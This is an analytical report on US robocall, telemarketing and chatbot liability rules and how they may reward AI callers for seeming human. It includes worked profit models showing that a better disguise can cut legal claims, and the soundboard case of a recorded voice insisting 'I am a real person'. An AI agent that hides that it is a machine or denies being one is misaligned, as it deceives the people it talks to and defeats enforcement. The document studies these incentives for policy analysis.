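# When liability rules reward AI agents for seeming human

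## What it means for a rule to reward seeming human

Companies in the United States can make sales calls using a live person, a recording, or an AI system that converses in a synthetic voice. Their legal duties depend on which one they use, even though the person who answers may not know which it is.

A human caller has the lightest duties. Under the federal telemarketing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a salesperson may call a home between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. without asking permission, unless the person has told that seller to stop or has put the number on the national do-not-call registry. A seller may still call a registered number if it has a written agreement or an existing business relationship with the person. The caller must promptly say who is selling, that it is a sales call, and what the product is.

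The company needs a signed written agreement before it calls someone to play a recording. The agreement has to cover calls from that seller, and the company may not make it a condition of buying anything. The recording must let the listener opt out at any time, by voice or keypress, and opting out must add the number to the seller's own do-not-call list and end the call.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone service, treats AI voices like recordings. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), it ruled that AI voices are "artificial" because no person is speaking. A company that uses one to sell therefore needs prior written consent, must name the business responsible for the call, and must offer an opt-out. The ruling did not require the company to tell the listener that the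 voice was AI. The FCC pointed out this gap in a proposal of the same title (September 2024), which would have required that disclosure at the start of each call. Without it, a company could follow every federal rule on artificial voices and still leave the listener believing that a person had called.

All of this concerns calls the company places. The limits on artificial voices do not cover systems that answer incoming calls, as the FCC noted in the same proposal, so they do not apply to an insurer's AI receptionist, however human it sounds.

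### Talking back and being taken for a person

The deployer is the company that puts an AI agent in front of customers or the public, whether or not it built the model. An insurer that rents a calling system from a software vendor is a deployer. State chatbot laws often place duties on deployers as well as developers, according to the law firm Wiley's survey *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* (Wiley Connect).

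An agent is scripted if it produces only messages that someone fixed in advance, whatever the other person says. It is responsive if its messages depend on what the other person says and nobody fixed them in advance. Hybrids include soundboard calls, in which a live operator picks recorded clips to suit the conversation. An agent passes as human when the people it deals with believe it is a person, whether or not anyone intended that.

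An agent passes as human when the person it is messaging believes it is human, so the same agent can pass with one customer and fail with the next. "Scripted" and "responsive" instead describe how the agent produces its messages.

An agent can be responsive without passing as human. For example, a customer might type a rambling question about a card fee from a trip abroad into a bank's chat window labeled "automated assistant." No programmer foresaw the question, but the agent gives a sensible answer. The agent is fully responsive, and the customer never thinks a clerk wrote the reply.

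A scripted agent can also pass as human, even if it understands nothing the listener says. A recording might open with "Hi, it's Dave, sorry, can you hear me?", pause, and then carry on regardless of the reply. People who hang up after ten seconds may well believe that a man named Dave called them. Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, makes this easier. Before the 2024 presidential primary, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a robocall in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary, as ABC News recalled in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

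The two properties often occur together. If a suspicious listener asks what the weather is like where the caller is sitting, a responsive agent may have a good answer, but a recording won't. A rule that favors responsive agents may not depend on what the listener believes, but this overlap makes it easy to mistake for a rule that favors deception.

### Three kinds of rule

Robocall rules burden scripted output by requiring a company to get consent before it sends a recorded voice, or under some rules any machine-made voice, to someone's phone. Companion-chatbot laws burden responsive output by imposing safety and disclosure duties on chatbots that give adaptive, humanlike replies and can keep up a relationship with a user. Bot-disclosure statutes require the deployer to say that an agent is not human when it could mislead a person into thinking it is. California's SB 1001, an older example,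 applies only when there is intent to mislead.

These rules give companies different incentives. A burden on recordings gives them a reason to sell something else, and conversational AI is the obvious alternative.

A burden on companion chatbots rewards seeming less human, because a deployer can avoid it by making the chatbot narrower. Wiley Connect reports that many of the companion laws exempt bots that only handle customer service or technical support. New York's definition depends on features that a company could leave out, such as remembering earlier conversations to personalize later ones, or asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

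Maine's disclosure statute, which took effect in September 2025, applies when a chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are talking to a person. On its face, the statute favors an agent that nobody could mistake for a person, because its deployer doesn't have to disclose anything.

So none of the three rules, as written, rewards a company with lower liability for fooling anyone. At most, a robocall rule may lower liability when the AI agent converses with the person it calls. The size of that reduction depends on the rule's wording, which differs between the two main federal laws on sales calls.

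### The TCPA and the TSR

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), codified as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, is the principal federal statute on automated calls. It prohibits calling a cellphone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", or using such a voice to deliver a message to a home line, without the prior express consent of the person called. The act exempts emergency calls and calls to collect debts owed to the federal government, and the FCC may add other exemptions, such as for noncommercial calls to homes. The act also restricts equipment that generates telephone numbers at random or in sequence and dials them, so it can apply to a company with live salespeople because of how the company dials.

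Congress left "artificial" and "prerecorded" undefined. The FCC filled the gap in 2024 with a test based on the source of the voice, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The FCC also refused any exception for technologies "that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent", as state attorneys general had urged. It relied on Congress's finding that people regard automated calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever their content. On this reading, an AI gains no advantage by being responsive or by passing as human.

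The consent requirement matters enough that people lobby against it. The Club for Growth, a conservative policy group, asked the FCC in August 2026 to let political groups use artificial and prerecorded voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). A company or campaign can try to avoid a rule by asking for an exemption as well as by redesigning its product.

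The duties on live and recorded sales calls described above come from the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR). A different agency issues it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) describes how the rule has expanded since 1995, including amendments in 2003 that created the do-not-call registry and amendments in 2008 that prohibited prerecorded messages in sales calls, subject to the written-agreement exception. Anyone who substantially helps a telemarketer while knowing of certain violations, or while consciously avoiding knowledge of them, also breaks the rule, and that could include a vendor of calling software.

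The TSR's robocall provision covers a call that "delivers a prerecorded message" and does not use the word "artificial". The FTC has affirmed that the rule's robocall prohibitions extend to voice cloning, so they cover a cloned voice reading a fixed text. A voice that composes its sentences during the call fits the word "prerecorded" less well. If any federal telephone rule rewards an agent for being responsive, it is more likely to be the TSR, because of this wording, than the TCPA as the FCC reads it.

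### Who can make a company pay

The FCC, state attorneys general, and anyone who receives an illegal call can enforce the TCPA. Suits by recipients matter most to a company's budget. Someone who gets a call in an unlawful artificial or prerecorded voice may sue for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. The $500 is called statutory damages because the statute sets the amount, and the plaintiff does not have to prove any loss to recover it. If the company acted willfully or knowingly, the court may increase the award up to threefold, so $500 can become $1,500. Ten thousand unlawful calls expose a company to $5 million, or $15 million at the higher rate.

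Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, but because the sum is the same for every call, lawyers can combine thousands of recipients' claims into one class action. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in a Texas federal court against a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates. The plaintiffs allege that an AI-generated telemarketing campaign to find clients violated federal and Texas law.

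Companies can also be sued privately over live calls, but on terms more favorable to them. Under the do-not-call part of the same statute, a person can sue only after receiving more than one call from the same company within twelve months. The award is "up to" $500, and the company has a defense if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. The robocall provision sets a flat $500, with no minimum number of calls and no such defense. These differences are a fair measure of how much more private legal risk a company takes on by using an artificial voice instead of a human one.

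Regulatory penalties, by contrast, go to the government, and officials decide whether to bring a case. For unintentional TCPA violations, the FCC can penalize only conduct from the year before its notice to the company. For intentional violations, it can go back four years and add up to $10,000 to the penalty.

In 2023 the FCC fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, who were behind robocalls that tried to frighten people out of voting by mail in 2020, $5,134,000. That equals the basic statutory damages on only about 10,000 calls, and the campaign called tens of thousands of people.

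The FTC and the states do almost all the enforcement of the TSR. Under the U.S. Code's *Actions by private persons*, private people may sue only if each has more than $50,000 in actual damages, and an unwanted sales call hardly ever costs anyone that much. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). This is roughly a hundred times the TCPA's $500, but it is a maximum, and a company pays nothing unless the agency pursues it. Chatbot laws also differ in who enforces them. In New York the attorney general enforces the companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California lets injured users sue.

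### Selection pressure

A liability rule can change which products are in use even when no designer intends to escape liability by building a humanlike agent, though some people do build them for that reason.

Suppose a rule covers only recordings, and a company can rent either a recorded pitch or a conversational AI. Each makes four cents of profit per call before legal costs. One recorded call in 10,000 leads to a $500 award, an average of five cents per call, so the recorded pitch loses an average of one cent per call. The conversational AI still makes four cents. Companies that rented the recording drop it or lose money, competitors copy whatever is still profitable, and vendors make more of it. This can happen even if nobody has read the statute closely or wants to deceive a customer.

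Selection pressure here means that products that cost less to run under a rule tend to spread and displace products that cost more. The pressure depends on the costs companies actually bear, so it is weak when lawsuits come years late or never, even if the statute is harsh.

In the imaginary case, the rule selects for responsiveness. Agents that pass as human may also become more common, because a responsive agent is harder to recognize as a machine, but the rule doesn't reward passing as human in itself. To find a reward for seeming human, we have to hold responsiveness fixed. Suppose two agents answer equally well and cost the same to build, but people recognize the first as software and take the second for a person. The law rewards seeming human if it makes the second agent cheaper to run, and the size of the reward is the amount saved. The deployer may prefer the second agent anyway,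 because customers buy more from a voice they believe is human, so only what the law adds to or takes away from that preference should be attributed to the law.

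## Theory: when a legal line makes human likeness pay

Companies rearranged their affairs around legal definitions long before anyone sold an AI voice. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, in research on tax and company accounts published from 1991 onward, call this creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Unlike a tax evader, who hides what he did, a creatively compliant company can disclose what it did, because its defense is that the rule, read closely, does not cover it.

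*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) gives an example from joint research. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its own accounts, so that investors could see everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. Suppose A wanted to borrow heavily for a risky takeover and keep the debt out of its accounts. It could set up B with equal numbers of ordinary and preference shares, taking the ordinary shares itself and giving the preference shares to its bank, so that A owned exactly half. A and the bank each appointed half the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board. But A's directors had two votes to the bank's one, so A could win every vote, and B's debts still stayed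 out of A's accounts. Household-name companies routinely used such "orphan subsidiaries" in the 1980s.

Parliament responded in 1989 with a much broader definition, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Legislators refused to define that phrase further, to avoid giving companies new wording to exploit. Companies got around the definition with deadlocked joint ventures, in which two companies each owned half of a third and said that neither actually exercised control. This kept the third company's debts out of both owners' accounts.

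Financial firms also avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying part of their employees' salaries in shares. The government then extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognized exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which wasn't traded on a recognized exchange but which employees could immediately turn into cash.

Clear thresholds lend themselves best to legal engineering, according to McBarnet (2010) in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, gave banks the most credit for capital they would never have to repay, such as equity. By 1989, some preference shares were permanent in legal form, but the bank could redeem them after five years. One banking lawyer told McBarnet that traders developed new products by finding out what customers wanted, working through the pricing models, and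 then asking what legal hurdles stood in the way.

Software developers can treat the law as a design problem too. Wu's *When Code Isn't Law* describes code design as one of several ways a group can cut its legal costs, alongside lobbying and tax avoidance. A vendor would be using code design this way if it replaced a recording with speech composed during the call in order to fall outside the TSR's term "prerecorded".

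Whether that defeats the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim was to keep machines from disturbing people at home, a conversational machine defeats it. But if the trouble with recordings was that nobody could interrupt them, ask them a question or tell them to stop, an agent that listens is an improvement, and the rule has worked. Buell makes the general point in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* that changing conduct to escape a penalty is sometimes deterrence, and is a failure of law only if the new conduct is as objectionable as the old.

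McBarnet's account also depends on lawyers and their clients treating the law as raw material to work on. Selection pressure can favor products just outside a legal line without that attitude, so a product's popularity there doesn't prove that anyone set out to dodge the rule.

### Rules, standards and the chill

If precise wording makes a law easier to evade, lawmakers might do better with vague wording. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a ban on sales calls after 9 p.m., whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterward, such as whether a call was unreasonably intrusive. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to use because companies have to predict what a court will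 decide, and the court then has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

Rules seem to suit something as common as a sales call, since an agency can settle a question once for millions of calls. But a company that wants to get around a rule can look it up just as easily as one that wants to follow it.

Tax authorities have tried to get the benefits of both by keeping their detailed rules and adding a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets them disregard an arrangement that satisfies every detailed rule but defeats the rules' purpose. The argument for it is that officials cannot anticipate every scheme like the fine-wine one, and a general rule lets them act against a new scheme without waiting for legislation.

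In December 2010 a British Treasury minister asked the barrister Graham Aaronson to study whether such a rule could deter tax avoidance "while providing certainty" (Hansard, 2011). Aaronson concluded that the existing tools, including specific anti-avoidance rules and a requirement to disclose schemes to the authorities, could not deal with some of the worst schemes. But a broad rule would need a system for clearing arrangements in advance, or it could put people off sensible planning (Tax Journal, *Anti-abuse rule will safeguard ‘centre ground’ of responsible tax planning, says Aaronson*). He therefore recommended a narrow rule (Tax Journal, *Aaronson recommends anti-abuse rule to counter ‘egregious’ tax avoidance*).

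Even the narrow version worried people. The Institute of Directors, a business group, welcomed the study but warned against a boundary so unclear that people would become wary of legitimate planning (Tax Journal, *Most businesses will not be worried by well-targeted anti-avoidance rule, says IoD*). When the text appeared, the law firm Macfarlanes complained in *The GAAR* (2012) that the rule tested for reasonableness, where Aaronson's had tested for artificiality, and so risked making normal tax planning uncertain. Parliament enacted the rule anyway (Dixon 2013, *The United Kingdom’s General Anti-Abuse Rule in Tax*).

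The worry is that a vague law chills honest companies, which give up lawful and useful things for fear of a court's later opinion. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when this happens. Their company chooses how far to push an activity that benefits it and harms others, such as running a railroad that throws sparks onto farmers' fields. Call the level of activity x, the company's benefit B(x) and the harm L(x). The best level for society, x\*, is the point at which a little more activity adds exactly as much harm as benefit. The company does not know where a court will draw the line. It knows only F(x), the chance that a court will find level x unlawful and make it pay for all the harm. Its expected profit is

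B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and, with a prime marking a rate of change, its gain from going slightly beyond x\* is

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

The term before the minus sign is the added harm that the company expects not to be held liable for, which gives it a reason to go too far. The term after it is the added risk of losing in court, multiplied by the whole amount the company would owe if it lost, which gives it a reason to hold back. If the second term is larger, the company stays further from the line than the law is meant to keep it.

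A vague legal standard can produce too much caution or too little. The pressure toward too much caution is strongest when the potential liability is large and a little extra care greatly reduces the chance of being found liable. Under a standard such as "no unduly humanlike agents", a bank might then give up a perfectly good phone assistant.

Vague powers also do little if officials are afraid to use them. In the early 1990s, Britain's accounting enforcer, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, announced that it would override technical compliance whenever accounts failed to give a "true and fair view". McBarnet found that by 2001 it had never done so. Regulators worry about losing in court, but winning can also backfire. In the leading British case against artificial tax schemes, the judges observed that the transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". The designers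 of later schemes added a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes, and spread the transactions over a longer period.

Buell proposes asking about the company's state of mind instead, using a good-faith test that singles out people who set out to evade the law. The test would apply to a vendor that designed an agent to escape a robocall rule, but it would be harder to use against a deployer that rented the same agent because it was cheap.

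### The deployer's sum

None of this yet separates a reward for responsiveness from a reward for passing as human. For that it helps to write down what a deployer stands to gain or lose on a sales campaign:

profit = (calls × sales rate × margin) − (calls × claim share × damages)

The margin is what the company earns on each sale before legal costs. The claim share is the fraction of calls that end in a claim the company pays. It can be tiny even when every call is illegal, because most people who get an illegal call do nothing about it.

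Making an agent more humanlike or responsive can raise profit in four ways. Some of these change the same part of the profit calculation, but for different reasons.

- The exemption effect is the gain from falling outside a rule because of how the agent behaves. It takes the claim share to zero. If the rule required consent, it also raises the number of calls the company may place.
- The proof effect is the gain from breaking a rule in a way that victims and regulators cannot detect or prove. The calls are still illegal, but the claim share falls.
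- The sales effect is the commercial gain from customers believing they are dealing with a person. It raises the sales rate.
- The attribution effect is the gain from blame or legal responsibility moving from the deployer to the agent. It lowers the damages the deployer pays on each claim, or lowers the claim share because people blame the software and leave the company alone.

The attribution effect could arise from laws that punish only intentional harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape such a law by giving the job to a program. They want courts to hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI. Where courts do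 this, the legal side of the attribution effect disappears.

### A worked example

A hypothetical law requires an automated caller to say that it is automated and awards $500 to anyone who gets a call without that statement. A company places 100,000 calls and earns $50 on each sale. These numbers and the rates in the table are invented, although $500 is also the TCPA's basic award.

| Calls | Sales rate | Earned on sales | Claim share | Paid in claims | Profit |
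|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and lawful | 1% | $50,000 | 0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Undisclosed, poor disguise | 2% | $100,000 | 0.2% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Undisclosed, good disguise | 2% | $100,000 | 0.02% | $10,000 | $90,000 |

Hiding that the caller is a machine earns the company an extra 50 cents per call on average, because it raises the chance of a $50 sale by one percentage point. At $500 per claim, the company breaks even if it pays claims on 0.1% of its calls. Below that share, breaking the law is more profitable than obeying it. The break-even share is the same for a thousand calls or a million, because the extra revenue and the claims both grow in proportion to the number of calls.

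The two undisclosed campaigns sell equally well and differ only in how many people collect, so the $90,000 difference between them is the proof effect of the better disguise. In practice, a more convincing voice would probably also sell more, but holding sales fixed separates the two effects.

Raising damages may not deter a well-disguised campaign. If the award is $1,500, as it can be under the TCPA for willful violations, the break-even share falls to about 0.033% and the poorly disguised campaign loses $200,000. The well-disguised one still makes $70,000, more than the lawful campaign earns. The higher award also triples the value of a good disguise, from $90,000 to $270,000. The well-disguised campaign earns less than the lawful one only if the award exceeds $2,500.

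The attribution effect works in the opposite direction. If the company could shift half of each $500 award to its software vendor, the break-even share would double to 0.2%, and the company would earn as much with even the poor disguise as it would by obeying the law.

### Exempting responsive agents

Now suppose the legislature exempts responsive agents from this law, and suppose they sell as well as scripted ones. A responsive agent that discloses it is an AI earns $50,000, as before, while one that doesn't earns $100,000 because nobody has a claim against it.

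The exemption is worth least to the companies with the best disguises. A company with a poor disguise could make at most $50,000 from a scripted agent, by obeying the law, so it gains up to $50,000 by switching to a responsive one. A company whose scripted agent was already escaping most claims made $90,000, so it gains only $10,000 by switching.

Once the company is exempt, hiding the machine still adds $50,000, but all of it comes from a thousand extra sales. A more convincing voice saves nothing in claims because the company no longer faces any. The exemption may well make hiding more common, but only by removing the threat of claims that had discouraged it. A company whose customers did not care whether they were talking to a machine would have the same reason to switch to a responsive agent, and could tell them on every call that it was a machine.

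The difference is easier to see under a rule that requires consent, as the main robocall rules do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 10,000 of the 100,000 people have agreed to automated calls. With a scripted agent, the company may call only those people, and at a 1% sales rate it earns $5,000. With an exempt responsive agent, it may call everyone, and at the same rate it earns $50,000, even if the agent says on every call that it is a machine. The extra $45,000 is entirely an exemption effect, and the company has deceived nobody.

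An exemption like this makes sense if responsive agents do less harm. If they don't, companies spend money to move from one legal category to another, with no benefit to the public. In *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), Sarel raised a similar concern about liability rules then proposed in the European Union. In practice, the rules would have applied strict liability (liability without fault) to high-risk AI systems and a fault-based test to the rest. Sarel argued that this division did not necessarily match the economic reasons for choosing between the two, and so could create inefficiencies.

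### What it takes to reward passing as human

Take again two agents that answer equally well, only one of which people recognize as a machine. Leaving sales aside, the convincing agent is more profitable only if its deployer pays less in claims. The claim share is itself a product of three fractions:

claim share = (share of calls that break the rule) × (share of those that lead to a claim) × (share of those claims that succeed)

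A more convincing agent reduces the deployer's expected liability only if it lowers one of these fractions or the damages that fall on the deployer. The attribution effect could do that, but only if the agent's resemblance to a human itself shifts blame away from the deployer. A program lacks intentions however human it sounds, so a gap in the law for unintended harm rewards the use of any software.

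The share of calls that break the rule depends on how human the voice sounds only if the legal test does. If a law covered only voices that an ordinary listener would recognize as artificial, a company could escape it by buying a more human-sounding voice. The exception for equivalents of a live agent, which the FCC refused in 2024, might have worked this way. Under the test the FCC adopted, how human the voice sounds doesn't affect whether a call breaks the rule.

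The other two fractions depend on resemblance whenever enforcement relies on the victim noticing that the caller was a machine. Someone who believes that a man named Dave called has no reason to look for a lawyer. Someone who only suspects the caller was a machine may be unable to meet a court's pleading standards, which set how much detail a lawsuit must contain at the outset. This can happen under any rule, even one that doesn't mention resemblance.

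In Calfee and Craswell's model, a company holds back because the chance of liability rises as it behaves worse. But if behaving worse means deceiving people more thoroughly, and thoroughly deceived people don't sue, the chance of liability falls as the deception improves. F′, the rate at which that chance changes, is then negative. The minus sign in front of F′ makes the whole term positive, so both parts of their formula give the company a reason to deceive people more.

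They also calculate the ideal flat penalty, which is the extra harm from going slightly further divided by the extra chance of being found liable. If that extra chance is negative, no flat penalty gives the right incentive at the margin. Raising the award can still persuade a company to obey the law, but it makes a good disguise more valuable to any company that keeps breaking it. Evidence that does not depend on the victim, such as a vendor's billing records, avoids the problem.

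Human likeness can have opposing effects under a bot-disclosure statute. Under Maine's, a more convincing agent is more likely to be covered but less likely to attract a complaint. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent's human likeness is scored as h, from 0 to 1, and that the statute covers it with probability h and a customer notices it is a machine with probability 1 − h. The chance that an undisclosed agent is both covered and noticed is then h(1 − h), which is highest when h is one half.

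On these assumptions, deployers of half-convincing agents face the most risk. The statute doesn't cover obvious robots, and near-perfect imitations are covered but hard to catch. The same law could therefore lead a deployer to make a clumsy chatbot more robotic or a good one more human, though in either case the deployer could simply disclose that it is an AI.

### Where the model falls short

The model treats each claim as separate, but a class action combines them. Suppose that 0.02% of the 100,000 people called, or 20 people, realize they spoke to a machine. If each sues alone for $500, the company pays $10,000. If one of them can sue on behalf of everyone called, the bill is $50 million. The company gained $50,000 by hiding that the caller was a machine, so hiding this loses money if the chance of such a judgment is above one in a thousand. The better disguise also loses most of its value,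 because reducing the number of people who might start the case from 200 to 20 matters little when only one is needed.

Class actions can therefore remove much of the proof effect, but only when they succeed. A lawyer has to find out who placed the calls, a judge has to agree that the recipients' claims are similar enough to try together, and the company has to have the money. A firm that earns $90,000 from a campaign cannot pay $50 million, and once a judgment exceeds what the firm owns, increasing it makes no difference to the firm. McBarnet describes Australian barristers who went bankrupt owing millions of dollars in tax, amid concern that their assets had stayed in the family. A small telemarketer can shut down and start again under another name.

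The calculation also leaves out reputation. A customer who later discovers that the friendly agent was software may cancel, ask for a refund, or tell other people. In the example, hiding this doubles sales, so even without any law it stops being profitable if the average margin on those sales falls from $50 to below $25. Reputation matters much more to a bank that hopes to keep its customers for decades than to a company that collects names for other businesses and never gives its own. But reputation suffers only if the customer finds out, so concern for it gives companies another reason, separate from the law, to improve the disguise.

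In the model, the deployer chooses how human its agent will sound, but many real deployers pick a ready-made agent from a vendor's list. They may not know the claim share in advance, and the vendor, which chooses the voice, may pay none of the damages. Such a vendor will build whatever deployers want to rent, which will be an agent with a convincing voice if they judge agents by sales and lawsuits arrive years later. The law then influences the vendor's design only slowly, as deployers with expensive claims cancel their subscriptions. Ayres and Balkin would place duties on each company in the chain according to its role, including those that build the underlying model, adapt it and offer it as a service. That would make the company that chooses the design bear the cost of claims.

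### What each effect predicts

If the exemption effect is at work, products should fall just outside a legal definition and change when the definition changes. Studies in other industries have looked for this kind of bunching at legal thresholds. We would also expect vendors to advertise openly that their agents are not robocalls, and deployers to adopt these agents whether or not they disclose that the caller is a machine. If a regulator extends "prerecorded" to cover generated speech and no deployer changes products, then deployers did not choose their products for the exemption.

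The proof effect predicts that agents will be most convincing, and least likely to admit what they are, where only the recipient of a call can start a case. They would be more candid where a regulator can demand call logs or a vendor's records. Companies would conceal more than the voice, using invented company names, borrowed telephone numbers and missing records. Court files would contain claims that failed because the plaintiff could not show that the voice was artificial. If damages went up, some companies would start obeying the law, while the rest would put more effort into hiding.

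If the sales effect dominates, companies will hide that an agent is an AI even where the law gives them no reason to, such as when an AI receptionist answers incoming calls. We would also expect disclosure to reduce sales measurably, and companies to resist it most where sales fall most. If customers buy just as readily from an agent that discloses it is an AI, a company that has an exemption has little reason to hide it.

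The attribution effect should show up in contracts that move damages from deployers to vendors, and in companies arguing in court that the agent acted on its own. We would also expect people to blame a company less for a mistake by its AI agent than for the same mistake by an employee. This would reward passing as human only if people blamed the company less when the agent seemed human than when it was plainly a machine.

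## Case histories: telephone sales products built around robocall rules

Years before software could hold a conversation, call centers were using two products that gave companies grounds to argue that the robocall rules did not apply to their calls. A soundboard plays recorded clips that a person picks during the call. A click-to-dial system places a call only when a person clicks to launch it. Many court files and agency letters document the companies' arguments.

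### How a soundboard works

A soundboard operator listens to the customer and presses on-screen buttons to play suitable prerecorded replies. Some clips are sales points or answers to common questions, and others are laughter or "mmm-hmm", according to Schnobrick and Birnbaum (2017) in *Sounding Off on the Soundboard*. The two, who worked in a law firm's regulatory defense group, wrote that an operator could often complete a whole call without speaking, and that the customer was nearly always "none the wiser". The operator can usually break in and talk if the clips run out.

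Companies had reasons unrelated to robocall rules for buying soundboards. One vendor advertised "Lead Generation without the Accent", meaning that an overseas worker could sound American. Recorded clips also let a company deliver legally required disclosures word for word on every call, and let people work on the phone even if a disability made their speech hard to understand.

### The 2008 amendment and the 2009 letter

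In 2003 the FTC required telemarketers to connect anyone who answered to a salesperson within two seconds, which nearly outlawed recorded sales calls without mentioning recordings. The 2008 amendment addressed recordings directly. From September 2009, it required a written agreement, which few strangers sign, before a sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". In *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the restrictions made marketing by robocall "prohibitively expensive".

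In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Wilkins (2018) recounted the FTC commissioners' reasoning that an unwanted call intrudes more when no human being is on the other end, and that reasonable consumers would find even interactive recordings coercive or abusive.

Call Assistant, a telemarketer that used a soundboard, asked the FTC's staff whether the amendment covered its calls. It said its operators heard every word the customer said, decided how to respond, and could interrupt a recording at any time. Lois Greisman, an associate director in the division that enforces the TSR, replied on September 11, 2009 that the amendment did not prohibit such calls. She wrote that it was aimed at recordings that do not let people interact "in a manner virtually indistinguishable from calls conducted by live operators". In a soundboard call, a live agent controlled what the customer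 heard. She added that this was the staff's opinion, which did not bind the commissioners and held only if the company's practice matched its description.

The phrase "virtually indistinguishable" looks like a reward for passing as human only when read out of context. Greisman's reasoning depended on a live person listening and choosing what came next, not on what the customer believed. The staff exempted responsive calls on the condition that a human provided the responsiveness, so an operator could have opened every call with "I'm going to play you some recordings" and kept the exemption.

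Industry lawyers Schnobrick and Birnbaum later argued that soundboard calls raised none of the concerns behind the amendment, partly because customers could hardly tell them from ordinary sales calls. By this reasoning, soundboard calls should be regulated more lightly in part because customers don't notice what they are.

The exemption was valuable because it let a company call strangers through a soundboard without their signatures, while a competitor that played the same sentences as one recording needed a signature from each person. The letter was not binding, but it still protected companies, because the FTC can collect civil penalties only from a company that knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. Judge Millett, who dissented from Wilkins's opinion, thought a company that reasonably relied on the letter would therefore escape penalties, and pointed out that the Commission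 had left the industry alone for seven years.

Soundboard companies said openly that they had relied on the letter to grow. One executive swore in a declaration that member companies of the Soundboard Association, the industry's trade group, "relied on that assurance as we developed and grew our businesses". In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018), which asked the Supreme Court to take its case, the association said that companies had built the industry around the letter over the following decade. These statements all come from people trying to keep the exemption, and none gives the number of calls or operators before and after 2009.

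### What operators did with it

In 2013 a telemarketer who called herself Samantha West phoned the Washington bureau chief of *TIME*. Reporters called back and asked whether she was a robot. The voice replied, "No I am a real person. Maybe we have a bad connection." They asked her to say "I'm not a robot", and she repeated that she was a real person.

A representative of Premier Health Plans, the company behind the calls, told the magazine that workers outside the United States were playing the clips because Americans found their accents hard to follow (TIME's *Robot Telemarketer Employer*). If so, someone had anticipated the question and recorded a denial, which was true in the sense that the worker playing it was human.

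The robocall rules gave the company no reason to record that line. A soundboard call was exempt from the TSR's recording provision because an operator ran it, regardless of what the customer believed. The company most likely recorded the line to help sales, since people who think they are talking to a machine tend to hang up. A customer who believed the denial would also have been less likely to complain.

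The FTC still received complaints. By 2016, its staff's view of soundboard calls differed from Call Assistant's on almost every point.

| What Call Assistant told the staff in 2009 | What the staff had learned by 2016 |
|---|---|
| The operator hears every word the customer says | Some operators routinely held separate conversations with several customers at once |
| The operator decides what to say in reply | Customers got recorded replies that did not fit their questions |
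| The operator can interrupt a recording at any time | Nobody came on the line when customers asked for a person, and some calls ended when they asked a question |

The staff also learned that companies running calls this way were citing the 2009 letter as a defense when consumers sued them.

At least some buyers wanted the product so that one operator could handle several calls at once. An operator who takes one call at a time costs as much per call as an ordinary telemarketer on the same wage, and the company also has to pay for the software. If the operator takes three calls at once, the labor cost of each call falls by two-thirds. A trade group representative told FTC staff in early 2016 that no call center would use soundboards if each operator could handle only one call at a time, because the investment would not pay off.

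The staff's account is the only record of that remark, and the person who made it had a reason to make a one-call limit sound ruinous. If the remark is even roughly right, the product that the staff exempted in 2009 had hardly any buyers. Call centers wanted the version that let an operator conduct several calls at once, a capability that Call Assistant had mentioned in public but left out of its letter.

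### The reversal

On November 10, 2016, Greisman withdrew her 2009 opinion letter, effective May 12, 2017. She reasoned that the letter had treated the soundboard as a stand-in for the operator's own voice, but nobody can use their own voice to hold several separate conversations at once. She also now read the rule literally and concluded that a soundboard call "delivers a prerecorded message" because a soundboard plays recordings.

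Under the literal reading, the rule covered a soundboard sales call even if a conscientious operator was handling only one customer, however responsive the operator was. The staff thought some one-to-one calls were little better than robocalls anyway, such as those in which an operator played a pitch and transferred anyone who said yes. The Cato Institute noted that companies could still use soundboards for incoming calls and for calls that sold nothing. Companies could also use them for sales calls to people who had consented in writing, and charities could use them to call previous donors (FTC (2018)).

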